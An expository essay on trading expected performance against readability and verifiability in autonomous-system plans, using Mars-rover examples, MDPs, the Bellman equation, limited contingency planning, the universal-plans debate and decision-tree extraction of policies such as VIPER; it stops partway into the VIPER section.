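# Optimal performance and verifiable plans in autonomous systems

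## Plans, policies and what it means to verify them

Autonomous systems are machines that pursue goals with little or no outside control while they operate. Examples include planetary rovers, satellites and driverless cars. In *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, Jones, Stafford and colleagues use nearly this definition for the American space agencies, and add that the system must behave appropriately in both known and unknown conditions.

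Engineers must decide in advance how an autonomous system will act. They can write its actions down as a plan, which people can read and check before the system runs. They can also describe the system and its surroundings in a mathematical model and have a computer work out a policy, which gives the best action for every situation in the model. The policy usually performs better on average if the model is right, but it may have thousands or millions of entries. Engineers then have to decide how much performance to give up for a plan or policy they can read.

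### Plans and policies

A plan is a set of actions fixed before execution, with any timing limits and branches written out. The simplest kind is a sequence that the machine carries out without feedback, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of the field, calls a "straight-line plan". A contingency plan adds a limited number of branches, each of which the machine takes when a stated condition holds during execution. For example, the machine might skip the second drive if the battery is below half at noon.

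A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the system may be in. Meuleau and Smith (2012) point out in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* that, over a finite period, the best policy amounts to a plan with a branch for every situation that might come up. In practice, plans and policies differ in how many branches they have and whether anyone can follow them all.

Engineers usually compute policies from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with four parts: the states the system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. For a rover, a state might record position, time of day and battery charge. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that helps predict the future.

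Expected performance is the average reward that a plan or policy earns according to a given model. In symbols, if $h$ is one possible history of the system, $V(h)$ the total reward along it and $\Pr(h \mid \pi)$ its probability under the policy $\pi$, then

$$EV(\pi) = \sum_h V(h)\,\Pr(h \mid \pi).$$

The probabilities in that sum come from the model. If they are wrong, so is the average, however carefully the computer worked it out.

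### A rover's afternoon

Suppose a rover has 6 hours of working time left. It first drives to a rock, and the drive takes 2, 3 or 4 hours with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. After that it has time for one activity. Drilling needs 4 hours and is worth 10 points, a panorama needs 3 hours and is worth 6, and a short image needs 2 hours and is worth 3. An activity that runs out of time earns nothing.

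| Choice after the drive | 4 hours left (0.3) | 3 hours left (0.4) | 2 hours left (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drill | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Always take the panorama | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Always take the short image | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Look at the clock, then choose | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 |

A team that will not accept a failed afternoon orders the short image, which always earns 3. The fixed plan with the highest average is the panorama, at (0.3 + 0.4) × 6 = 4.2, but it earns nothing on three afternoons in ten. Drilling every time averages 3, the same as the short image, so a team that compares only averages cannot tell a certain 3 from a 30 per cent chance of 10.

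The optimal policy waits until the drive is over and picks the most valuable activity that still fits. On average it earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 3 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 6.3. It never earns less than 3, so in this model it beats the cautious plan without taking any extra risk.

It is also only three lines long. The 3.3-point gap between the cautious plan and the policy therefore comes from ignoring the clock, and keeping the rule readable has not reduced performance so far. Readability starts to reduce performance when the rule becomes too complex for a person to follow and engineers have to cut branches, leaving a single branch in the smallest case.

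### The Bellman equation

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) set out the method that finds such policies. Bellman observed that one needs to know only what to do now, given the current state, rather than the whole sequence of decisions, as long as one can say how good each possible next state is. The older approach was to list every possible sequence and compare the results. Two choices at each of a hundred steps give about 10³⁰ sequences, and when chance affects the outcomes, even that list is not enough.

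In plain words, the value of a state is what the best available action brings: its immediate reward, plus the average value of the states it may lead to. For a system whose state is fully visible, and in the notation of Meuleau and Smith, this reads

$$V_t(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big], \qquad V_H(s) = 0.$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at time $t$, $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in that state, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, though it can stay at 1 for a problem that lasts one afternoon. $H$ is the horizon, the time when the problem ends and no further reward is possible. The computation starts at the horizon and works backwards.

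For the rover's afternoon, this calculation takes two steps. After the drive, the value is 10 with four hours left, 6 with three and 3 with two. Before the drive, only one action is available and it gives no immediate reward, so the value is the average of those three numbers, about 6.3.

The equation also shows why the fixed plan does worse. A team that commits before the drive gets the largest of three averages, max(3, 4.2, 3) = 4.2, while a team that follows the policy gets the average of three maxima, which can never be smaller. Within the model, therefore, no fixed plan can beat the optimal policy. The two are equal when waiting brings no useful information. For example, if the drive always took three hours, both would earn 6.

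*Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, 2013), a NASA Ames paper first presented in 2002, works through a more realistic version. Its rover can approach a target, dig, back up and take spectral images worth 100, or it can take a high-resolution photograph worth 10. Both time and energy are uncertain. If the rover starts at 13:45, planning for the worst case leads it to take the photograph, which yields a certain 10. The plan to dig and take spectral images yields 0 in the worst case, 32 in the average case and 100 in the best.

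To find the optimal policy for this handful of actions, the researchers divided time into 420 steps and energy into 200, which gave a model of about 2.7 million states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions, and a real daily plan had on the order of a hundred actions, so they judged the method unworkable at that size.

Part of that judgement was soon out of date. In *Scaling Up Decision Theoretic Planning to Planetary Rover Problems*, Meuleau, Dearden and Washington found optimal plans for a model of NASA's K9 test rover in under a second with three scientific goals and in under a minute with five, though they simplified the problem by treating the resource use of each action as certain. Better algorithms and faster computers keep increasing what engineers can compute, but they don't increase how much an operator can read before the day's commands have to go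 out.

### Optimal, readable, verified

People often confuse three properties when they call a system safe or well designed. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward in the given model. A plan or policy is readable if a qualified operator can work out from the document, in the time available, what the system will do in a given situation. Otherwise it is opaque. A plan or policy is verified if somebody has shown that it meets a written specification. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

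For optimality alone, take the rover in Horstmann and Zilberstein, in *Automated Generation of Understandable Contingency Plans*. It stands on a slope with seven positions and has 240 seconds to collect data, worth 10 a time at the bottom and 100 at the top. If it is not back in the middle when time runs out, it loses 10,000 points. The optimal policy, written as a table, has about 1,500 entries, and few operators would get far with it. (Some of the trouble is the format, since the same policy also yielded a plan of six boxes.)

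An optimal policy also doesn't necessarily bring the rover back on time every time, because the penalty discourages lateness without forbidding it. A one per cent risk of being late lowers the score by 100 points on average, which is what one more experiment at the top would earn, so an optimal policy could accept a slightly smaller risk to do that experiment. A mission rule that the rover must never be late is a different requirement and needs a separate check.

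The plan "Drive, then take the panorama" is readable enough for anyone to follow, but it earns 4.2 when 6.3 is possible. If the mission requires some data every afternoon, the plan also fails to meet that requirement three times in ten.

A policy can be verified without being optimal or readable. Suppose a program that ignores the rewards produces another table for the rover on the slope, as long as the first. A second program checks every entry the rover could reach, assuming each action takes as long as possible, and confirms that the rover always gets back in time. The engineers now have a proof, but they still cannot read the table, and following it may earn very little reward.

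That last case also shows why engineers separate verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether the specification and the system meet users' needs. The rover on the slope starts where it has to finish, so a table that keeps it parked there all day passes the check but collects no scientific data.

Model error is a difference between the model and the real system or environment. If drilling in the afternoon example really takes four and a half hours, the policy still calls for drilling whenever four hours remain, but now earns nothing on those days. Its true average falls from 6.3 to 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3, although it remains optimal for the model it came from. A proof that relied on the same four-hour figure would likewise be mathematically sound but wrong about Mars.

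Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) write in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of expert workshops, that an argument for safety is useful only in its intended context and that whoever makes it should state its assumptions. Horstmann and Zilberstein make a similar point about policies, warning that one computed from an inaccurate model may behave oddly in ways that are hard to detect.

A readable plan can help people catch mistakes in the model, which formal verification does not do. An engineer who knows the drill might read the line "four hours left: drill" and object that four hours is too short. No calculation on the model could have revealed this problem, because the model never included what the engineer knows. The engineer has a fair chance of catching the mistake in a three-line plan, but much less chance in one of 1,500 lines. How often real operators catch such mistakes has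 to be measured, and people can also trust a simple-looking plan more than they should. Jones and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing a "trusted" system, which has met its assessor's threshold of confidence, from a "trustworthy" one, which should meet it.

An opaque policy can still be inspected in some ways. Topcu and colleagues note that failures are easier to trace to their causes when a system always takes the same action in the same state. A policy table of any length has that property. If the rover recorded its state, an engineer can look up the entry that caused a failure, but only after the failure has happened.

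### Why spacecraft make the question acute

On Earth, an operator can often watch an autonomous machine and stop it, but this is impossible with a Mars rover. Meuleau and colleagues put the signal delay at roughly 20 minutes, though it varies with the distance between the planets. The rover may also be on the far side of Mars, and many other missions share the Deep Space Network, the set of large antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. The two Mars Exploration Rovers that landed in 2004 were designed for contact with the ground only twice per Martian day, and Bresina and colleagues give one set of commands a day as typical.

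Bresina and colleagues give three reasons why a rover cannot rely on making a new plan whenever the old one fails. First, computers that tolerate radiation and run on little power are slow, so the rover cannot always replan in time. Second, many actions are risky enough to need approval from the ground. Third, some emergencies need preparation. During a landing or an entry into orbit, for example, a backup system may have to be warmed up in advance because there is no time to do it after the main system fails, however fast the planner is.

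The ground team for a Mars rover plans and checks each day's work in advance. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) describes this process, based on interviews with ten people who work on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. Scientists keep a strategic plan for the next two or three months and a more detailed one for the next three to five Martian days. The team then builds an exact plan for the next day, using the first day of the detailed plan and the latest data from the rover. Scientists choose observations, engineers run simulations to see which ones fit, and everyone reviews the results on visual timelines until they agree. Engineers then translate the plan into commands and send them to the rover. The rover normally departs from the plan only minimally, though the Mars 2020 mission has since moved part of the scheduling onto Perseverance itself.

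This routine explains much of the demand for simple plans, for which Meuleau and Smith give three reasons. Scientists and operators have to understand the plan and be able to change it. Engineers have to simulate it in detail, with models of light, heat, energy, motion and terrain, in limited time. The plan also has to be sent over a low-bandwidth radio link and stored in a small memory. Only the first reason is about human understanding, so a policy that everyone could read would still be unwelcome if it took a week to simulate.

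The mission also has only one rover, which nobody can repair or replace. An average is a natural measure for a fleet, or for a machine that can try again the next day. With a single rover, a bad enough day ends the mission. An MDP can represent this with a state that the rover never leaves and in which it earns no further reward, so that the average counts all the science lost with the rover. But the average leaves out any way of losing the rover that the model's builders did not think of.

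Caution also reduces performance by a measurable amount. According to *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014), rover teams planned very conservatively, using worst-case estimates of time and energy. Sojourner, the small rover of the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission, ran fixed sequences of time-stamped commands. Horstmann and Zilberstein call this the safest method but report that Sojourner lost an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of its time to failed plans; Bresina and colleagues give 40 to 75 per cent. These are rough figures for one early mission, and they measure time lost because plans could not adapt. A few readable branches, as in the afternoon example, might have recovered much of that time.

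### The claim to be examined

Horstmann and Zilberstein end by recommending their method for mission-critical work, where "the ability to understand and verify a plan is as important as its optimality". This claim motivates the research but is not one of its findings. Their experiments measured computing time and a complexity score based on the number of steps, branches and conditions in a plan. They concede that complexity is partly subjective, and they did not test whether operators understood the resulting plans. They do report that NASA avoided MDP-based planning at the time because it considered the method too risky. This is good evidence of what a careful organisation preferred in the early 2000s, but weaker evidence that the preference was correct.

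The sentence also treats verifiability and readability as if they were the same, but a policy can have one without the other. If a program can verify a policy that no person can read, the need for verification doesn't justify readable plans. The case for them then depends on people noticing things that the model leaves out, and it weakens if operators misread even short plans. But people who understand a plan may catch an error that would have ended the mission, and no gain in average reward makes up for losing a rover.

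The claim that verifiable plans are "as important as" optimal performance can't be tested until a team says how many points of expected reward it would give up for a plan it can read. That number depends on how likely a serious model error is, how often a reader would find it, and how much harm a missed error would do. Topcu and colleagues accept that some circumstances call for calculated risks in return for higher performance. A team could reasonably choose a different number for a rover in its first week on Mars than for the same rover five years later, when it has met its main goals and its wheels are wearing out.

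## The best plan with a fixed number of branches

If operators can follow only a short plan, they will want the best one. Limited contingency planning is the problem of finding the plan with the highest expected performance among those with at most $k$ branch points. At a branch point, the machine takes a reading, such as the time, and picks a branch. When $k = 0$, the problem is called conformant planning, and its solution is the best fixed sequence of actions. The optimal policy is the solution when there is no limit on $k$.

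For the rover that drives to a rock and then has two, three or four hours left, the best plans are short enough to write out.

| Branch points | Best plan after the drive | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the panorama | 4.2 |
| 1 | Drill if 4 hours remain, otherwise take the panorama | 5.4 |
| 2 | Drill if 4 hours remain, take the panorama if 3 remain, otherwise take the short image | 6.3 |

Adding one branch point to the fixed plan recovers 1.2 of the 2.1 points that separate it from the optimal policy, and a second recovers the remaining 0.9. The one-branch plan still scores zero on three afternoons in ten. A team that objects to this could instead use the branch to order the panorama if at least three hours remain and the short image otherwise. That plan averages 5.1 points, 0.3 less than the other one-branch plan, but never scores below 3.

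The table assumes that every branch point has two exits. In the basic version of Meuleau and Smith's method, a branch point has one exit for every possible reading, and a plan with a single three-exit branch point already earns 6.3. Limiting the number of branch points therefore limits the length of a plan only if the number of exits per branch point is also limited.

### Planning without looking

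Limiting the number of branches makes a plan shorter but not easier to compute. Meuleau and Smith argue that limited contingency planning is harder than planning with no branches, called conformant planning, or with unlimited branches. It has far more candidate plans than conformant planning, and the usual form of Bellman's method, which makes optimal policies practical to compute, doesn't work for it.

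The usual method needs only the value of each state, because the machine will see which state it is in before it acts. A limited plan doesn't react between branch points, so it must use the same action in every state the machine might be in. To choose that action, the planner also needs the probability of each state. For example, suppose the afternoon is worth 10, 6 or 3 points with four, three or two hours left. To choose an activity without looking at the clock, the planner must also know how likely each amount of time is.

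Meuleau and Smith therefore have the planner carry a belief, a probability distribution over states. This turns the task into a partially observable MDP, a model in which the decision-maker has incomplete information about the current state. A rover can read its own clock at any time, but the model deliberately hides the reading and reveals it only through a special action, "observe and branch". This action takes no time and earns no reward, but it uses up one of the $k$ branch points.

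Let $V_t^k(x)$ be the best expected reward from time $t$ onwards, given the belief $x$ and $k$ unused branch points. An ordinary action $a$ is worth

$$Q_t^k(x,a) = \sum_s x(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma\,V_{t+1}^k(x^a), \qquad x^a(s') = \sum_s x(s)\,T(s,a,s').$$

The sum on the left is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the machine may be in. The formula on the right gives the probability of each state the action may lead to. The machine gets no new information during this step, and $k$ stays the same.

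At a branch point the planner chooses a threshold $\theta$ for some measured quantity $o$, such as the hours left. It then divides the other $k-1$ branch points between the two exits, giving $j$ of them to one side and the rest to the other:

$$B_t^k(x) = \max_{\theta,\,j}\Big[\Pr(o \le \theta \mid x)\,V_t^{\,j}(x_{\le\theta}) + \Pr(o > \theta \mid x)\,V_t^{\,k-1-j}(x_{>\theta})\Big].$$

Here $x_{\le\theta}$ is the belief after a reading at or below the threshold. To get it, the planner removes the states that the reading excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The value of the belief is the better of the two options,

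$$V_t^k(x) = \max\Big\{B_t^k(x),\ \max_a Q_t^k(x,a)\Big\}, \qquad V_H^k(x) = 0,$$

and when $k = 0$ only the ordinary actions remain.

In the afternoon example, a branch before the drive is useless, because the clock shows the same time every day. The drive produces the belief 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for four, three and two hours. Without a branch, the best activity is the panorama, at 4.2. With one branch, the planner compares two thresholds:

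- If it separates four hours from the rest, drilling contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3. On the other side the probabilities rescale to 4/7 and 3/7, and the panorama is the best single activity there, with an average of 6 × 4/7, or about 3.43. The total is 3 + 0.7 × 3.43 = 5.4.
- If it separates two hours from the rest, the total is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1.

With two branch points, the planner uses one as before and places the other on the side that still includes both three hours and two. Separating those cases raises the average on that side from 3.43 to 4.71, which brings the total to 6.3. A second branch on the four-hour side would add nothing, because nothing there is uncertain.

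How a plan is allowed to branch strongly affects the amount of computation. Suppose there are ten possible readings and three branch points. By Meuleau and Smith's formulas, the planner has 55 options at the first branch point if every reading gets its own exit, because it can share the two remaining branch points among ten exits in 55 ways. With two exits, it has 3,066 options if readings can be grouped in any way, but only 27 if they must be divided by a threshold. Thresholds are also easier for an operator to understand, who can follow "if the battery is below half" but would probably struggle with a condition that grouped 20, 50 and 90 per cent together.

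The algorithm starts with the values of plans with no branch points and makes one backward pass through time for each additional branch point, reusing the results of earlier passes. A team can see how much each additional branch point would improve the plan and stop when the improvement no longer justifies the extra reading.

A seemingly simpler method, which penalizes each branch and raises the penalty until the plan is short enough, may not find the best plan with the resulting number of branches. The penalty applies only when the machine reaches the branch, so the planner will prefer branches in unlikely situations, which add little to the average penalty.

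### Tigers, mazes and a large empty room

Meuleau and Smith tested their algorithm on three small problems. In the tiger problem, an agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the safe door 85 per cent of the time. Opening the safe door earns 6 points, while opening the tiger's door loses 10. After the agent opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

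An agent that may not branch cannot use what it hears. Opening a door blindly loses 2 points on average, so the best unbranched plan is to listen at every step and never open anything. A single branch lets the agent listen once and open the door that seems safe, which averages −1 + 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.6 points over two steps. Working through the rules for slightly longer games gives these values:

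| Steps | No branch point | At most one on any route | At most two on any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.6 | 1.855 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.6 | 5.2 |

In the three-step game, another branch adds only about a quarter of a point, because all it does is let the agent listen twice before opening a door. In the four-step game it adds 4.6 points, exactly as much as the previous branch, because the agent now has time to play twice and each round needs its own decision. One more branch can therefore be worth much more when the plan is a single step longer.

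Another test used an 11-position maze from Horstmann and Zilberstein, where each action moves the agent one or two squares with equal probability. The agent can detect only the walls around it, which gives eight possible observations, so a plan with one branch point can have up to eight different endings.

Meuleau and Smith compared their algorithm with a program that generated and evaluated every possible plan. Their algorithm handled longer horizons far better in the tiger problem and the maze, but it was slower in an empty room of ten by ten squares. It was slower there because it computed the best plan for every possible belief, while the exhaustive program considered only the few squares that an agent starting in the middle of the room could reach in a short time. They suggest combining the two approaches.

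These problems are far smaller than the digging rover problem of Bresina and colleagues. The formulation also assumes a finite list of states and one action at a time, whereas a rover's activities overlap and use continuous amounts of time and energy. Bresina and colleagues explain that engineers cannot simply divide those amounts into fixed steps, because the right division depends on the goal. Placing an instrument on a particular feature of a rock requires the rover's position to be accurate, but taking a picture from another angle allows a much larger error. Solar panels also rule out a single backward pass, because they let the rover's energy rise as well as fall.

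### Choosing where to branch

Practical planners for large problems begin with an ordinary plan and add branches one at a time. Drummond, Bresina and Swanson (1994) developed this approach in *Just-In-Case Scheduling* to keep an automatic telescope working through the night without an operator. Each observation may begin only within a set interval, and its length varies because the time needed to centre a star is unpredictable. If an observation finishes too early or too late for the next one, the schedule breaks, and the telescope sits idle while a computer makes a new one. Leaving enough spare time for the worst case would prevent this, but the telescope would then waste part of every night waiting.

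Their program works through the schedule and estimates the earliest and latest times each observation could finish. The uncertainty grows with each action. In one illustration, a schedule starts exactly at time 9, its first action ends between 17 and 21, and its second ends between 25 and 37. For each observation, the program multiplies the probability that the telescope reaches it by the probability that it arrives outside the permitted interval. It selects the point where the schedule is most likely to break, has the scheduler plan the rest of the night from there, and stores the result as a branch. Then it looks for the next most likely break, including in the branches it has added.

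The researchers tried this on a real list of requests that produced a schedule of 116 observations, and simulated 1,000 nights after adding each branch. The original schedule had a 40 per cent chance of lasting the whole night and a 40 per cent chance of stopping 14 per cent of the way through. Adding one branch removed that early break, but the replacement schedule could break a quarter of the way through the night. With ten branches, the telescope got through 96 per cent of the night on average. Each branch took about a minute to compute, so an hour of computing before dusk would have been enough for about fifty.

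The result held despite a mild model error. The program treated all durations within a range as equally likely, while the simulator drew them from a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation. The telescope was also unusually predictable, with durations that typically varied by about 2.5 per cent of their average. When the researchers increased that figure, performance fell, especially for schedules with few branches. The drive in the afternoon example has a standard deviation of about 26 per cent of its average, roughly ten times the telescope's figure.

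Drummond and colleagues did not aim for a readable plan. Every branch contains a new schedule for the rest of the night, and no person had to approve the result. They also measured how much of the night the telescope used, but not the scientific value of its observations. Readability and scientific value both matter for a rover.

Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Contingency Planning*, adapted the method for Mars and found that the point where a plan is most likely to fail is often a poor place for a branch. In their example, a rover has 20 units of energy and a plan with two actions, each of which uses between 5 and 15 units. The plan is most likely to fail during the second action, but by then the rover has no energy left for an alternative. The useful branch comes after the first action, when the rover can still do something else.

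Dearden and colleagues therefore rank branch points by the reward they would add. If $r$ is the amount of time or energy left at some point, $P(r)$ its probability, $V_m(r)$ the value of continuing with the main plan and $V_b(r)$ the value of the best alternative, then

$$\text{Gain} = \int_0^\infty P(r)\,\max\{0,\ V_b(r) - V_m(r)\}\,dr.$$

The rover should take the branch wherever the alternative is worth more than the main plan, so the branch condition is the point where the two value curves cross.

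The two rules lead to different plans for the rover's afternoon. Both start from the plan that assumes average durations, which is the panorama because the drive takes three hours on average. The telescope rule adds a branch where the plan can fail. The panorama fails when two hours remain, so the rule adds the short image for that case and reaches an expected value of 5.1. The rule of Dearden and colleagues compares the gain from that branch, 0.3 × (3 − 0) = 0.9, with the gain from drilling when four hours remain, 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2. It therefore adds drilling instead and reaches 5.4. The telescope rule misses this option because the panorama still succeeds when four hours remain, even though drilling would be more valuable.

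The formula requires $V_b$, but finding it means planning the branch, and planning every possible branch would take too long. Dearden and colleagues estimate it by working backwards from the goals and adding up the energy needed to reach them, as if each action always used its average amount. In their example, 25 units of energy are enough for the main goal, so the estimate is 5 points, and 30 units are enough for a smaller goal as well, so the estimate rises to 6. A real rover with exactly 25 units would sometimes run out. The method also adds whichever branch looks best at the time without reconsidering earlier choices, so it can miss the best combination. The researchers were still building the software and reported no experiments.

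The best position for a branch depends on when the rover starts, and a difference of minutes can change it. Bresina and colleagues compared one-branch plans for their digging rover, which could also survey the area with a low-resolution panorama and take spectral images of any rocks it found. If the rover started early enough, the best plans delayed the decision until part of the digging sequence was done, when it was easier to tell whether the 100-point images would still fit. For a start between about 13:40 and 13:48, it was better to switch to the survey immediately, which earned an average of 55 points. For later starts, the best plan began the digging sequence anyway, in case an early action finished unusually fast, and kept the high-resolution photograph as a fallback. A team that approves a branched plan in the morning therefore also relies on its forecast of when the rover will start.

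### The dispute over universal plans

All these methods assume that nobody can write down a response to every situation. AI researchers debated this assumption in the late 1980s. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a single plan that would compactly contain every ordinary plan for a task. Events during execution would determine which part the robot followed. His example was a robot stacking blocks near a baby who sometimes knocked them over. In the terms used here, a universal plan is a policy, though Schoppers derived it from goals rather than rewards.

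Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied with a counting argument that such plans would be far too large. A robot with $n$ yes-or-no sensors can encounter $2^n$ situations. If it can switch each of $a$ actions on or off, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ different universal plans. There are at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits with $g$ logic gates, far fewer than the number of plans unless $g$ is enormous. Most universal plans therefore need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of sensors. For a robot with one action, the two formulas are equal at about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million gates with 30.

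Ginsberg illustrated the problem with a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The robot could face more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. He added that a universal plan could be short if the sensors determined most of the solution, for example by reporting which block to move next, but then the sensors' designer would have had to solve the problem.

*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) presents a program named Blockhead as the answer. It copies any stack of lettered blocks, and Chapman demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead's decision circuit has 152 gates. The program moves a few markers around an image of the scene, finds the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, looks for another block with the same letter, clears away whatever is on top of it and puts it in place. Then it moves up one block and repeats. It never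 represents the positions of the other blocks, because they don't affect what it should do next.

Chapman argues that Ginsberg counted arbitrary functions, while real tasks have structure. Ginsberg's argument, he writes, would also make computer vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, a later analysis of the debate, describes Ginsberg's claim as being about "almost all" universal plans. Such a claim can be true without applying to the few plans that engineers want. Schoppers defended his approach in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, published in the same issue of AI Magazine as Chapman's article (Vol. 10 No. 4, 1989).

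Chapman shows convincingly that counting situations cannot establish how long a particular policy must be. His example is weaker evidence that short policies are common, because he calls the problem trivial and the 152 gates leave out the visual system, which in his program read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. Whether a given policy has a short form has to be worked out case by case.

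Ginsberg did not dispute that a designer could prepare for "all the reasonably likely contingencies", provided that the machine could make a new plan when something else happened. Bresina and colleagues make the same distinction for rovers, with branches for the important contingencies and replanning for the rest.

The argument was about how much a machine could store, and a modern chip can hold far more than 20 million gates. But operators are still limited by how much they can read. Blockhead's routine fits in a paragraph, even though it covers 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

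### When a few branches are enough

Drummond and colleagues give three conditions under which a few branches make a schedule much more reliable, and their telescope met all three. The original schedule must have a real chance of failing, or there is little to gain. A small number of breaks must account for most of that chance. And the replacement schedules must be no more fragile than the original, or every repair creates more work than it saves.

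The tiger problem fails the second condition when the game lasts several rounds, because every round contributes equally to the total. A longer rover mission has the same difficulty. If one plan has to cover five afternoons like the one in the example, the optimal policy earns 5 × 6.3 = 31.5 points and the best unbranched plan earns 5 × 4.2 = 21. With two branch points for the whole plan, a team can at best follow the optimal policy on only one afternoon, for a total of 23.1.

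A tree-shaped plan would need 242 branch points to match the policy. The branches of a tree never rejoin, so each of the first afternoon's three possible outcomes needs its own copy of the second afternoon, and so on. If the branches could rejoin at the end of each day, ten branch points would be enough. A person could express the same behaviour with the three lines from the table and the words "do this every afternoon".

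The number of branch points is therefore only a rough measure of readability. Meuleau and Smith acknowledge that plans can take more compact forms than trees. They chose trees because a rover uses up its resources and so never returns to the same state, and because NASA required plans that end at a fixed time and contain no loops. Such plans are simple to simulate from start to finish, but they make repetitive behaviour look more complicated than it is.

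Rare emergencies also need separate treatment. Suppose a heater has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and a failure destroys a rover worth 10,000 points unless the plan includes a branch that switches to the spare heater. The telescope rule ranks breaks only by probability, so it would place this one among the last to deal with. Under the gain formula, the branch is worth 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points, several times more than any branch in the afternoon example, so a planner using the formula would add it first.

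## Rewriting an optimal policy as a small tree or program

Engineers can also start by computing or training the strongest policy they can, even if no one can read it, and then look for a small policy that performs almost as well. The small policy is usually a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests that lead to an action. For the rover's afternoon, the first test is whether at least four hours remain. If so, the rover drills. If not, a second test of whether at least three hours remain decides between the panorama and the short image.

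Such a tree resembles a plan with a limited number of branches, but the machine repeats the tests each time it has to act, so the same two tests work for one afternoon or five.

### The price of interpretability

Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, define the price of interpretability as the optimal value minus the best value that any readable policy can reach:

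$$PI = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_R} J(\pi).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, $\Pi_R$ is the subset that counts as readable, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ for a given mix of starting states. In the afternoon example, requiring a readable policy lowers the best expected reward by 2.1 points if the tree may contain no tests, 0.9 if it may contain one, and zero if it may contain two. The loss always depends on how "readable" is defined.

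Garcia and colleagues studied drug treatment for high blood pressure, focusing on policies that never give a sicker patient lighter treatment than a healthier one, a rule doctors would find natural. The optimal policy sometimes broke this rule. In a model of 66.5 million American patients, the best policies that followed it came close to the optimum and saved more than 3,246 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 patients compared with current clinical guidelines.

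Most experiments don't directly measure how much performance is lost by requiring a small tree. They compare the optimal policy with one particular small tree, so the difference also includes any performance lost because the search missed a better small tree.

### Copying a neural network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. It needs the network's choice of action in each state and an estimate of what every other action would have earned. It then repeats four steps:

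1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the data, in which states where a mistake could cost more appear more often.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time and picks the test that best separates the actions.

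After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that performed best. The first two steps come from an older method, DAGGER. Running the tree itself is important because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached, and the tree must choose good actions there too.

VIPER's own contribution is the weighting in the third step. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

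where $V^*(s)$ is the expected reward if the network stays in control, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the machine takes action $a$ first and the network takes over afterwards. The difference is the most that one wrong action could lose.

Suppose the rover's tree may contain only one test, which separates either four hours or two hours from the rest. Both trees choose the panorama for the remaining cases, so the first is wrong when two hours are left and the second when four are left. Each disagrees with the optimal policy on three afternoons in ten, so a method that only counts disagreements cannot choose between them. VIPER weights a mistake by 7 with four hours left (10 for drilling minus 3 for the short image), 6 with three hours and 3 with two. It therefore picks the first tree, which drills when four hours are left and earns 5.4 instead of 5.1.

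Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case. The optimal policy goes left along a corridor and turns off near the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with it at every step except the turn but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees at almost every step, yet its reward is less than one point below the optimal policy's. Agreement with a good policy is therefore a poor measure of how well a copy performs.

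An exact formula connects the two. If $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the copy $\pi$ reaches at time $t$, its total shortfall is

$$V_0^*(s_0) - V_0^\pi(s_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^\pi}\big[V_t^*(s) - Q_t^*(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

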